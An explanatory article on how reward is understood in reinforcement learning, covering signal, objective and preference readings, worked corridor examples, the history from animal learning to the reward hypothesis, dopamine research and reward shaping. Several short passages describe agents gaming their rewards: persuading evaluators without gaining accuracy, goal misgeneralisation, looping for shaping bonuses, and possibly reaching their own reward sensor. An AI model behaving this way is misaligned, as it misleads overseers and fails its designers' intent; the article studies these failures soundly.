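# What reward is in reinforcement learning: signal, objective or preference

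## What a reward function is and three ways to read it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a number called reward. The system acts and receives a reward, without being shown the correct action, and a learning rule adjusts it so that actions that tend to bring high rewards become more likely. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play backgammon and Go and to control robots, and it is now a standard stage in training language models, the systems behind chatbots. Psychologists and neuroscientists use much the same mathematics to describe how animals learn from food and pain.

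Researchers understand well how to compute with reward, but it is less clear what the number represents. That question is easier to ask once the reader has seen how the computation works.

### The learning loop

At each time step, the system (called the "agent") receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward. For a chess program, the observation is the board, the action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. For a chatbot in training, the action can be a whole reply and the reward can be a score for that reply.

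Theorists usually simplify this loop to a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule p(s′ | s, a) for the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the present state holds everything relevant to what comes next. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the latest step. Some goals do not fit this form. In the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) gives the example of a player in the video game Minecraft whose task is to shear a sheep for wool. A single frame may not show whether the player has done this, so the researchers on that project built a reward that scores the last several frames together.

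A policy, π(a | s), is the rule by which the system chooses: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Any γ below 1 keeps the sum finite even if the process never ends, provided the rewards themselves stay within bounds. Murphy also gives it a more intuitive sense: to discount by γ is to assume a chance of 1 − γ that everything stops at the next step. The value of a state, finally, is the return to expect from it under a given policy:

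V(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

### A corridor with three rooms

For example, suppose a system can go left or right through three rooms in a row, A, B and C. If it goes left in A, it hits a wall and stays there. Entering C brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step brings 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Under a policy of always going right, the value of B is 1, because the next step brings the reward. The value of A is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

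The discount gives the system a reason to take the shorter route. From B, a system that goes left and then walks back through A still reaches C, but two steps late, so the detour is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with 1 for going straight in. With γ = 1, both routes would be worth the same, and the system would have no reason to hurry. With γ = 0, only the last step would count, so a system in A would have no reason to prefer one move over another. Murphy gets the same results with a slightly longer corridor and concludes that the designer has to choose the discount as well as the reward function.

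So far this is arithmetic done from outside by someone with a map. A learning system usually has no map and must estimate values from experience. One widely used method, temporal-difference learning, corrects the estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the new room, minus the old estimate. The learning rate η sets how much of that difference is added to the old estimate. If both estimates start at 0 and η is 0.5, the first walk down the corridor from A raises the estimate for B to 0.5. The estimate for A stays at 0, because the step to B gives no reward and the estimate for B was still 0 when the agent took it. The estimates for A and B are 0.225 and 0.75 after the second walk, and 0.45 and 0.875 after the third. Over repeated walks, the effect of the reward at C spreads back through B to A, and the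 estimates settle near 0.9 and 1.

### Reading the 1

One can read the 1 in this example as a signal, meaning an event that causes changes in the system. It enters the bracket, pushes the estimates up, and so strengthens the behaviour that came before it. This description doesn't require the corridor to have a purpose.

One can also read the reward function as an objective. Murphy states the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, and on that view the 1 is part of the statement of a problem. The problem has a solution (go right) whether or not any system learns it. The reward hypothesis, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that all goals can be thought of in this way, generalises this reading.

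The 1 can also be read as a record of someone's preference for being in C, and for getting there sooner rather than later. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) argues that a reward of "7" means nothing by itself. In the paper's terms, borrowed from linguistics, reward is syntax, a notation, and its meaning is a preference between policies. Different reward functions can express the same preference, just as two differently built sentences can describe the same dog chasing the same cat.

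Authors who treat reward as a preference differ on whose preference it is. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), Lu, Van Roy and colleagues use the reward function to represent the agent's own preferences. They deliberately depart from the more common view, in which the environment sends a designated reward signal, and define reward as a function of the history, the action and the new observation. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the true reward function represents the designer's preferences and is unknown to the agent.

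When all goes well, the three readings agree. A person prefers C and writes that preference down as an objective, which a device delivers as a signal. The readings differ once something about the reward number changes.

Suppose that the reward for entering C doubles from 1 to 2. Read as a signal, the larger reward changes the estimates more. The estimate for B rises to 1 on the first walk instead of 0.5, and the estimates for A and B approach 1.8 and 2. This can change behaviour. A common rule called Boltzmann exploration picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(worth/τ), where the "temperature" τ sets how random the choice is. With the original reward, going right from room B is worth 1 and going left is worth 0.81. At a temperature of 0.1, the rule picks right about 87% of the time, and doubling the reward raises this to about 98%. Read as an objective, the doubled reward defines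 the same task, because the return of every policy doubles and the best policy stays best. This works because the corridor has only one reward. If entering C also carried a penalty of 1.5, doubling the reward but not the penalty would make C worth entering when before it was better avoided. Read as a preference, the doubled reward expresses the same preference as the original. Abel and Ho base this on a classical result about utility, which is that the numbers representing a preference are fixed only up to multiplication by a positive constant and the addition of another constant.

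They extend the argument from utility to reward. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy, but adding a constant to every reward can change it if episodes can differ in length. If we add 1 to the reward for each step in the corridor, entering C gives 2 and any other step gives 1. Walking from A to C then has a return of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, while bumping into the wall forever has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the best policy is now to stay in A.

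Suppose a faulty sensor sends a reward of 1 whenever the system hits the wall in A. The learning rule puts whatever arrives as r into the bracket and has no term for mistakes, so a learner that tries the wall often enough will settle there, since the wall is again worth 10. On the objective reading, how well the system is doing depends on whether the objective is the reward function or the reward signal. If it is the reward function, the rule on paper, then hitting the wall still earns 0 and the system is performing badly. If it is the reward signal, the numbers that actually arrive, then hitting the wall has become the task and the system is performing perfectly. On the preference reading, the 1 is a false record, because whoever wanted the system in C still wants it there.

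Developers commonly deploy a trained system where it receives no reward. If learning has stopped too, the signal reading predicts that the system will carry on to C, because nothing is left to change its policy. If learning continues without the payouts, the estimate for B falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and the behaviour loses its support. The written reward rule still ranks policies as before, whether or not anyone applies it. But if the objective is to collect delivered rewards, all actions tie because none of them earns anything. On the preference reading, the preference for C does not change.

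### Reward, value and utility

People often use "rewarding" and "valuable" interchangeably, but the theory distinguishes reward from value. Reward is what an agent receives immediately, while value is the total reward it can expect from a state onward. The step from A to B has a reward of 0, so it would seem pointless to someone who looked only at rewards, but B has a value of 1. Systems that choose well choose by value, although values derive entirely from rewards.

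A utility function belongs to the theory of choice under uncertainty. It assigns numbers to outcomes so that ranking gambles by expected value matches a set of preferences. Murphy treats maximising expected summed reward as a case of maximising expected utility, so the return plays the role of utility. Suppose room A has a trapdoor that drops the system into C at once with probability 0.85 and otherwise out of the building for good. The trapdoor's expected return is 0.85, which is less than the 0.9 for walking. If the probability rises to 0.95, the trapdoor has the higher expected return. By writing "1 for C, discount 0.9", the designer has decided, perhaps without noticing, how much risk is worth taking to avoid a delay. A person who would never take the trapdoor at 0.95 has a preference that these numbers don't represent. The axioms behind utility theory determine which preferences rewards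 can represent.

### What "the system's goal" can mean

Suppose the designer's goal is to have parcels delivered to C. The reward function gives 1 for entering C, even if the system arrives without a parcel. The trained system may amount to a table with two entries: in A go right, and in B go right. Whether such a table has an aim is debatable. If it does, "go right" describes the aim as well as "get to C" does, because C was always on the right during training, so both aims would have led to the same behavior.

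Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, draw a similar division. Their "ideal specification" is what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug promptly without breaking anything. The "design specification" is the mathematical stand-in that goes into the system, such as a bonus for keeping away from other objects and a penalty for slowness. The "revealed specification" is how the system behaves in use. This is not quite the same as a learned aim, because different aims, or no aim at all, can produce the same behaviour.

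A reward function normally differs from what its designer wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* assumes that the true reward function is too complex to codify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy, such as a neural network fitted to people's choices between options. The paper also assumes that the proxy carries no information about the environment beyond what the true reward carries, which means that whoever writes the proxy has no private knowledge of where it will fail.

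An agent can also learn an aim that differs from its reward, even when the reward is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this "goal misgeneralisation" and distinguishes it from "goal misspecification", in which the reward itself is wrong. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which AI systems trained on people's feedback became more persuasive, so that evaluators more often judged their answers correct, although the answers were no more accurate than before. Its example of misgeneralisation is an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

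How easily this happens depends partly on what training optimises. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that the failure remains possible when training approximately maximises average return over its environments. For example, if C lies on the left in one corridor out of a thousand, a policy of always going right loses only about a thousandth of the average return, so it is still nearly optimal. Minimax regret instead minimises the largest shortfall from the best achievable return in any environment, and by that measure the policy fails completely because of the one reversed corridor. The paper proves that this second objective rules out misgeneralisation. In its grid-world experiments, training methods based on minimax regret were more robust than the standard one, though they did not always find the minimax regret policy.

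### Writing a specification

Someone who has to specify what a system should do starts with a sentence, such as "get the parcels to C", and turns it into a number. If the finished system fails, "the system has the wrong goal" could describe several problems that need different fixes. If the system stands against the wall in A, the sensor may be at fault, and rewriting a sound reward function would not help. If it arrives in C without parcels, the sensor is fine and the reward function needs rewriting. If it does well until someone rearranges the building, both may be fine, and the remedy is to train it on more varied corridors.

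The same gap occurs outside reinforcement learning. Rudner and Toner describe a résumé-screening tool that Amazon trained on the résumés of people it had already hired. Amazon wanted the tool to rate strong candidates highly, but its objective was to give high ratings to candidates who resembled past hires, and it learned to mark down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers took several months to discover this. Checking the tool against its written objective would not have revealed the fault, because it was meeting that objective well.

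## From reinforcement in animals to the reward hypothesis, 1898 to 2004

In the corridor example, the reward of 1 raised the learner's estimates and determined which route was best. These two uses of reward come from different fields. Psychologists used reward to explain why an animal's behaviour changes. Mathematicians who worked on planning used it as a payoff to add up, and their theory did not require a learner. Researchers combined the two ideas in the 1980s, and some of the wording of Sutton's reward hypothesis comes from each.

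### Reward as a cause of learning

In 1898 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike published a study of hungry cats that he had shut in wooden boxes, with food outside. A cat could open the door by pulling a loop of string, for instance. At first it scratched and bit at everything until it pulled the loop by accident. Over many trials the cat stopped making the useless movements and escaped faster. The improvement was mostly gradual, and Thorndike concluded that the cats had not solved the problem by reasoning.

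He later generalised this as the law of effect. In his 1911 version, if satisfaction closely follows a response, the response becomes more firmly connected with the situation and is more likely to recur there. Discomfort weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges*, calls this the basic principle of reinforcement learning. On Thorndike's account, the cat gains a link between being in the box and pulling the loop. The food helps to form the link but isn't part of it, so the law applies whether or not the cat expects food or aims at it.

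B. F. Skinner dropped the reference to satisfaction. In *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938), he described rats that pressed a lever for food. He called something a reinforcer if responses became more frequent when it followed them, whether or not the animal enjoyed it.

Critics objected that this makes the law of effect empty, because if a reinforcer is whatever strengthens behaviour, the law is true by definition. The psychologist Paul Meehl answered in 1950 that a researcher can identify a reinforcer in one situation and predict that it will work in others. If food pellets strengthen lever pressing, they should also strengthen turning left in a maze, and that prediction could be wrong. Meehl's reply makes the law an empirical claim, but it still treats reward only as a cause of behaviour, without reference to anything the animal is trying to achieve.

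Maze experiments by Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik in 1930 were harder to explain by reinforcement. One group of rats found food at the end of the maze every day, and another never did. A third group found none until the eleventh day, and then its errors fell almost at once to the level of the rats that had always found food. These rats had evidently learned the layout without food and used that knowledge once there was food to reach. If so, food was less a cause of their learning than a goal of their behaviour, which is closer to treating reward as an objective.

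### Reward as a payoff in planning

The mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming in the 1950s to solve problems in which someone makes a sequence of decisions and each one affects the choices that come later. His 1957 work includes the Markov decision process. The central equation says that a state is worth the payoff of the best action there plus the discounted worth of wherever that action leads:

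V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

In the corridor, one can work backwards from the end, calculating B's value of 1 and then A's value of 0.9, without any walks through it.

Ronald Howard's *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960) describes a toymaker whose current toy is either popular or unpopular. A week with a popular toy earns 6 units on average, and a week with an unpopular one loses 3. The toymaker can spend money on advertising while the toy is popular and on research while it is not. This spending reduces the weekly gain to 4 and increases the loss to 5, but popular toys stay popular longer and new successes come sooner. Someone who looked only at this week's accounts would spend nothing. Howard's method, policy iteration, calculates how much each state is worth under the current policy, switches to any action that looks better, and repeats until nothing changes.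 In this example, the resulting policy is to spend in both states, which raises average weekly income from 1 unit to 2.

This calculation works even if nobody receives any money. The payoffs are entries in a table, next to the probabilities, and the best policy can be calculated from the table before the first week begins. Doubling every payoff would not change the toymaker's best policy, whereas under Thorndike's law a greater satisfaction strengthens a response more. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, stress that dynamic programming began purely as a technique of optimal control, before reinforcement learning existed.

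### How the two ideas merged

Early computer scientists began from the psychological idea of reinforcement. In 1948 Alan Turing described a machine with a "pleasure-pain system". When the machine had no settled action for a situation, it would choose one at random and record it tentatively. A pain stimulus would cancel the tentative entries, and a pleasure stimulus would make them permanent.

A scheme like this works poorly when pleasure comes late. Marvin Minsky called this the credit assignment problem in a 1961 survey of artificial intelligence. A player who wins at checkers has made dozens of moves, some of them probably bad, but gets only one result. The law of effect favours the move just before the reward, which may have been trivial if the game was decided much earlier.

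Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program already had a way round this. It scored board positions with a formula, which it adjusted to bring the current position's score closer to the scores of positions further ahead. The program could then credit a good move as soon as it led to a better-scoring position, without waiting for the game to end. Barto points out that moving an earlier estimate towards a later one is also the basic operation of dynamic programming. He and his colleagues found no reference to Bellman in Samuel's publications, or to Samuel in Bellman's.

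Barto came to the subject through a hypothesis by A. Harry Klopf, a physiologist who worked for the US Air Force. Klopf proposed in 1972 that each neuron is a hedonist that works to maximise a local equivalent of pleasure and minimise a local equivalent of pain. In the late 1970s Barto joined a project at the University of Massachusetts to judge whether the idea had merit, and Sutton joined later as a graduate student. Klopf's mechanism is the law of effect applied to connections between neurons. Thorndike's law only describes what happens to a connection after satisfaction, whereas Klopf's neurons seek as much satisfaction as possible, so in his theory the cause of learning is also an objective.

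The project's review of earlier research found that many researchers who thought they were studying trial and error had built systems that learned from corrections. A correction compares the system's output with the right output, whereas a reward only evaluates what happened, and whoever supplies it may not know the right output. Barto compares this to a critic who has not seen a film and rates it by its effect on another viewer. The comparison also shows how little information a reward conveys, since nobody could tell from a low rating which scene to cut.

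In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson combined reward with prediction in a program that balanced a pole on a moving cart. The only feedback was a penalty when the pole fell. One component, the critic, learned to predict the penalty, and the other, the actor, learned from changes in that prediction. When the pole began to tip, the prediction worsened, so the actor could learn before the pole fell.

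Chris Watkins made the connection with Bellman explicit in 1989. His method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The rule takes its maximum from Bellman's equation and its small correction after each experience from trial-and-error learning. In room B of the corridor, the estimate for going right approaches 1 and the estimate for going left approaches 0.81, even if the learner often moves at random. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge to the optimal values in a finite problem, provided the learner keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. The r in this rule is both an event in the learner's experience, as in Thorndike's boxes, and a payoff in the problem the learner is solving, as in Howard's tables.

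Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program learned from more than a million games against itself and played close to the level of the world's best players. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and Barto and his colleagues estimated that a single pass of dynamic programming through all of them would have taken the fastest computers of the day more than 1,000 years. Tesauro's program instead concentrated on the positions that came up in its games.

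### The error in a prediction of juice

The temporal-difference rule corrects an estimate by a fraction of this quantity:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Researchers call δ the temporal-difference error or, in neuroscience, the reward prediction error. It is positive when things turn out better than predicted, negative when they turn out worse, and zero when they go as predicted.

Suppose a light comes on, and after a short pause a monkey gets a drop of juice worth 1. The discount is again 0.9 and the learning rate 0.5. The light comes on without warning, so assume that the value of the moment before it stays at 0. The light corresponds to room A and the pause to room B, and their values rise from 0 towards 0.9 and 1 respectively.

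| | Error when the light comes on | Error when the pause begins | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Third trial | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| After learning | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| After learning, juice withheld | 0.81 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial nothing predicts the juice, so the error equals the whole reward. After learning, the pause has a value of 1, and the error at the juice is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The error at the light is now 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error at the time it was due is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

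### Dopamine and the error

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) used this equation to interpret recordings from single neurons in the midbrains of alert monkeys. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical that many people had thought was the brain's pleasure or reward signal. Montague et al. (1996) had already set out a similar model. Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that journals rejected that earlier paper seven times.

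In one task, a monkey got fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired at the light instead of the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its normal rate just when the juice would have come. This drop came more than a second after the light, with no other event in between to mark the time. These responses match the table's first row and its two rows for the time after learning.

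In a related experiment, the juice came half a second earlier or later than usual, and the neurons again fired a burst when it arrived. Their firing dipped at the usual time only when the juice was late. Schultz and colleagues report that each type of response occurred in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons, and that the neurons responded in much the same way to a small piece of apple as to juice. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not produce the bursts.

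Dopamine activity therefore matched the prediction error rather than the reward. The monkey received the same juice on the last day of training as on the first, but the burst of dopamine activity that had followed the juice was gone. In the model, dopamine neurons receive reward as one of their inputs and send the rest of the brain the difference between that input and the prediction.

The result also changes the law of effect. Thorndike tied the strength of learning to the size of the satisfaction, but on the error account an animal learns nothing from a large reward that it fully expects. Leon Kamin had already found behavioural evidence for this in the 1960s. If a rat first learned that a light predicted an outcome, and the experimenter then added a sound to the light, the rat learned little or nothing about the sound. Psychologists call this blocking. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues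 used blocking to test whether dopamine causes learning or only accompanies it. They activated rats' dopamine neurons with light pulses at the moment of an expected reward, in effect adding an artificial error, and the rats then did learn about the added cue.

Schultz and colleagues gave the cue a separate adjustable weight for every time step after it appeared so that their model would reproduce the dip at the right moment, but they conceded that virtually nothing was known about how the brain keeps track of such intervals. They also noted that a single number doesn't specify the kind of reward, so an animal that learned from it alone might approach food when it was thirsty. The model also starts from a measure of reward, r, without explaining how the brain arrives at it. In an engineered system, they observe, the design goals determine r.

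### Wanting and liking

The psychologist Kent Berridge watched rats' faces to test whether dopamine, if not the reward itself, might be the pleasure. Rats, like human infants, make characteristic licking movements when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. In 1998, Berridge and Terry Robinson reported on rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. The rats would not eat on their own and would have starved without tube feeding, but they made the usual licking movements when the researchers put sugar solution into their mouths. Conversely, mutant mice with unusually high levels of dopamine went after sweet food more eagerly than normal mice but showed no more signs of enjoying it.

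Berridge concluded that dopamine serves "wanting", the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on behaviour, and that other brain systems produce "liking". He puts both words in quotation marks because he means processes that may occur without conscious feeling. The distinction could explain why people with addictions may crave a drug they no longer much enjoy.

The distinction also poses a problem for the simplest version of the error account, in which cues acquire stored values through repeated experience. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a lever signalled a squirt of extremely salty water, and the rats learned to shrink away from it. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats' bodies crave salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, although salt had never tasted good to them. A stored value could have changed only after the rats had tasted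 the salt again and liked it. One reply is to let the learner recompute values from its current bodily state and what it knows about the lever. Such a learner can still maximise reward, but past errors alone no longer determine what a cue is worth.

Sutton also separates reward from feeling. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, an account of a public discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, describes pleasure and pain as biological signals of reward that can diverge from it, as when an athlete trains through pain. Sutton and Haas disagreed about exactly how pleasure and pain relate to reward.

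### Challenges to the error account

Researchers in the 2010s noticed that dopamine often rises slowly as an animal approaches a reward. This looks more like value, which grows as the goal comes nearer, than like a brief prediction error. In 2020, HyungGoo Kim and colleagues tested the two interpretations with mice moving through a virtual corridor towards a reward. They sometimes teleported the mice forward. If dopamine tracked value, it should have jumped to a higher level and stayed there, but it spiked briefly, as an error would. The slow rise also fits the error account if value climbs so steeply near the goal that each step produces a small positive error.

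In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues posed a more radical challenge. They proposed that animals learn backwards, searching their memory after an important event for what came before it, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. Their evidence included mice that received drops of sugar water at random times. The dopamine response to each drop grew with experience, whereas on the standard account it should stay level or shrink because the setting itself comes to predict sugar.

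Lechen Qian and colleagues replied with experiments in which they gave mice extra rewards between trials, which made the cue less informative about when reward would come. The dopamine response to the cue fell, as both theories predict, but it fell much less when a second cue signalled the extra rewards. A temporal-difference model reproduced this result once it represented the time between trials properly, and the backward-looking model did not. This is good evidence against the backward-looking model. However, the predictions of a temporal-difference model depend heavily on how the modeller divides experience into states, and the theory is hard to refute if the modeller can choose those states after seeing the data.

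Other work is more favourable to the original equation. In the table, the error moves gradually from the juice to the light, and on the third trial it is largest in the pause between them. Early recordings had not shown this movement, and critics counted its absence against the model. Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues found it in mice in 2022. Luke Coddington and colleagues argued in 2023, however, that dopamine in their mice controlled how fast the animals learned from their actions and was not the error they learned from. The error account probably describes part of what dopamine does but leaves out a good deal. None of the rival accounts revives the older idea that dopamine is the reward.

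### Reward in the standard textbook

Sutton and Barto presented the combined theory in *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, the field's standard textbook. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they make two stipulations about reward.

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore belong to the environment, as do an animal's muscles. So does the reward computation, even when it physically happens inside the same body or machine. The agent may know exactly how its reward is computed and still find the task hard, just as a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it. But the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to alter it at will. This is a rule for setting up the mathematics, and it cannot ensure that a real machine has no way to reach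 its own reward sensor.

They also stipulate that reward should express what the designer wants done, not how to do it. A chess program should earn reward for winning and not for taking pieces, since otherwise it might find a way to take pieces while losing the game. Samuel's checkers program, a forerunner in the same tradition, measured its success by its advantage in pieces, which usually goes with winning, but not in the cases the textbook warns about.

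The line between what to achieve and how to achieve it is less sharp in the chapter's other examples. To teach a robot to walk, researchers rewarded it on each time step in proportion to its forward motion. A robot in a maze often gets −1 for each time step until it escapes, which makes speed part of the task whether or not anyone cares about it. The textbook also suggests giving a can-collecting robot a negative reward when somebody yells at it. That reward reflects a person's displeasure, which brings preference into a theory built from reinforcement and payoffs.

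### The reward hypothesis, phrase by phrase

In 2004 Sutton stated the field's working assumption in one sentence on his website: "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...". The textbook credits the computer scientist Michael Littman with suggesting the hypothesis. Sutton reported that Littman called it the reinforcement learning hypothesis. Sutton thought the name apt because Markov decision processes had always had rewards, but only reinforcement learning had seriously proposed reward maximisation as a model of a complete intelligent agent.

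In a discussion published by AIhub, Sutton defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, a definition that goes back to John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains that if the hypothesis is true and all goals are reward maximisation, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build an intelligent machine. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis as one of three assumptions that have shaped the field. It recommends a nuanced approach to the hypothesis and urges researchers to abandon the other two assumptions entirely.

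Littman has defended the reward hypothesis in a lecture, though he also raised difficulties, such as people who care more about avoiding the worst outcome than about doing well on average. His defence extends the proverb about giving a man a fish. Giving him the fish is like programming a behaviour directly, and teaching him to fish is like training a system on examples. But if he acquires a taste for fish, he will work out how to get them even when circumstances change. That taste is an objective the man carries with him, whereas a fish that strengthened whatever he had just done would be a reinforcer in Skinner's sense. Sutton's sentence uses the word "reward" for both, and different phrases in it reflect different readings.

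The phrase "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" refers to preferences, which exist before anyone expresses them as numbers. "We" could mean either the agents that have the goals or the people who build the agents. Bowling and colleagues treat the two cases separately, expressing a goal as a ranking of possible histories made by the agent in one case and by its designer in the other. Because the hypothesis covers "all" goals, a single goal that could not be described as reward maximization would refute it.

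The words "can be well thought of as" make the hypothesis a claim about description. It can be true of a cat that has never represented a number, as long as some reward function ranks the cat's options in the same order as its goals do. Reward in this sense is an objective that an observer ascribes to the cat, and it implies nothing about what caused the cat's behaviour or what the cat has in mind. The phrase also leaves open how good the description has to be. Bowling and colleagues count it as good enough if the reward ranks every pair of policies exactly as the goal does, and they prove which conditions a set of preferences must meet for such a reward to exist.

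The idea of maximizing reward comes from Bellman and Howard. Under the law of effect, reward strengthens behaviour, but an animal can follow that law without ever reaching a maximum. In 1979 Richard Herrnstein and Gene Heyman gave pigeons a choice between a key that gave food after enough time and a key that gave food after enough pecks. The pigeons could have collected the most food by working mainly at the second key and checking the first now and then. Instead, they roughly matched their pecks to the food each key had yielded, and so got less food than they could have.

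The phrase **"the expected value of the cumulative sum"** also comes from planning theory, and it carries assumptions about preference. Summing rewards assumes that a large enough gain later can always offset a loss now, as with the toymaker's advertising. Taking the expected value assumes indifference between a certain return and a gamble with the same average, which Littman's cautious people reject. A designer can try to build caution into the rewards, for instance with a heavy penalty for disaster, but enough reward elsewhere would still offset the penalty. The sentence does not mention discounting. Bowling and colleagues add a discount that can vary from step to step, so that the hypothesis covers tasks that end as well as tasks that go on forever.

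A **scalar** is a single number, and both older theories used one. Thorndike's satisfaction came in greater and lesser degrees, and Howard's payoffs were sums of money. Because the reward is a single number, people who want a taxi to be safe, punctual and economical must decide how much of one quality is worth how much of another. In their lecture slides, Sutton and Barto ask whether a scalar reward is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

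The hypothesis describes reward as a **"received signal"**, something delivered to the learner as it was in the animal laboratory. Howard's payoffs were entries in a table, whereas a received signal may differ from what anyone intended. In the corridor with the faulty sensor, the system maximises the signal it receives by standing against the wall, but what "we mean" by its goal is that it should be in C. The hypothesis equates the goal with maximising the received signal, which is correct only where the sensor works.

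## Separating the training reward from the goal, 1998 to 2010

A reward signal can differ from what its designer intends even when every sensor works. A reward that matches the task exactly often comes too rarely for a learner to find, so designers add rewards along the way. The learner maximises the sum of all these rewards, so the added ones can change the task.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

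Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that keeps falling over will rarely reach a distant goal by luck, so they also gave it a small reward for riding in the right direction. Researchers call this reward shaping. The term "shaping" comes from Skinner's psychology, where a trainer leads an animal to a hard task through a series of easier ones.

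At first the agent received a bonus for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride the bicycle in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, according to a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent earned the bonus on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and was not penalised on the other half.

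The corridor from A through B to C can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for each entry to B, since B is on the way to C. Walking straight from A to C now has a return of 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Walking back and forth between A and B earns the bonus on every other step:

0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.81² × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / 0.19 ≈ 2.63

The best policy therefore never enters C. A bonus below about 0.21 would have been harmless, because the loop would not have been worthwhile. But that threshold depends on the reward at C, the discount and the layout of the rooms, so a designer who doesn't know the environment well can't calculate it.

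### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of bonus that is safe in any environment. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be a rough guess at how promising the state is. The bonus for a step from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A step to a more promising state usually earns something, and a step back costs something. To see why this can't change the best policy, add up the discounted bonuses along a path from s₀ to s_T:

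[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of every state between the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the path stops at a final state with a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left. If the path never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards 0 and the result is the same, provided the potentials are bounded. Because the agent's choices don't affect where it started, the bonuses change the return of every policy from that state by the same amount, and the policies' ranking stays the same.

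Giving B a potential of 0.5 and A and C a potential of 0 fixes the corridor example. Entering B from A then adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and leaving B in either direction subtracts 0.5. A lap from A to B and back is worth 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. The straight walk to C is worth 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, the same as it was without a bonus.

The requirement that final states have a potential of 0 explains why adding 1 to every reward made it best to stay at the wall. A bonus of 1 per step corresponds to a potential of −10 in every room, since 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. But C ends the episode, so its potential has to be 0, and the bonus for entering it should be 10 instead of 1. The larger bonus makes up for all the later bonuses the agent gives up by finishing. With that correction, walking to C is worth 10.9 and staying at the wall is still worth 10.

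Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. As *Robusta* (2021) restates it, if a bonus does not come from any potential, then there is some environment and some task reward for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. A designer who doesn't know the environment therefore can't guarantee that such a bonus will preserve the best policy, though it may do no harm in a particular case. A flat bonus of 0.1 for entering B doesn't change the best policy in the corridor as it stands, but it would make looping the best policy if the reward for C were only 0.4.

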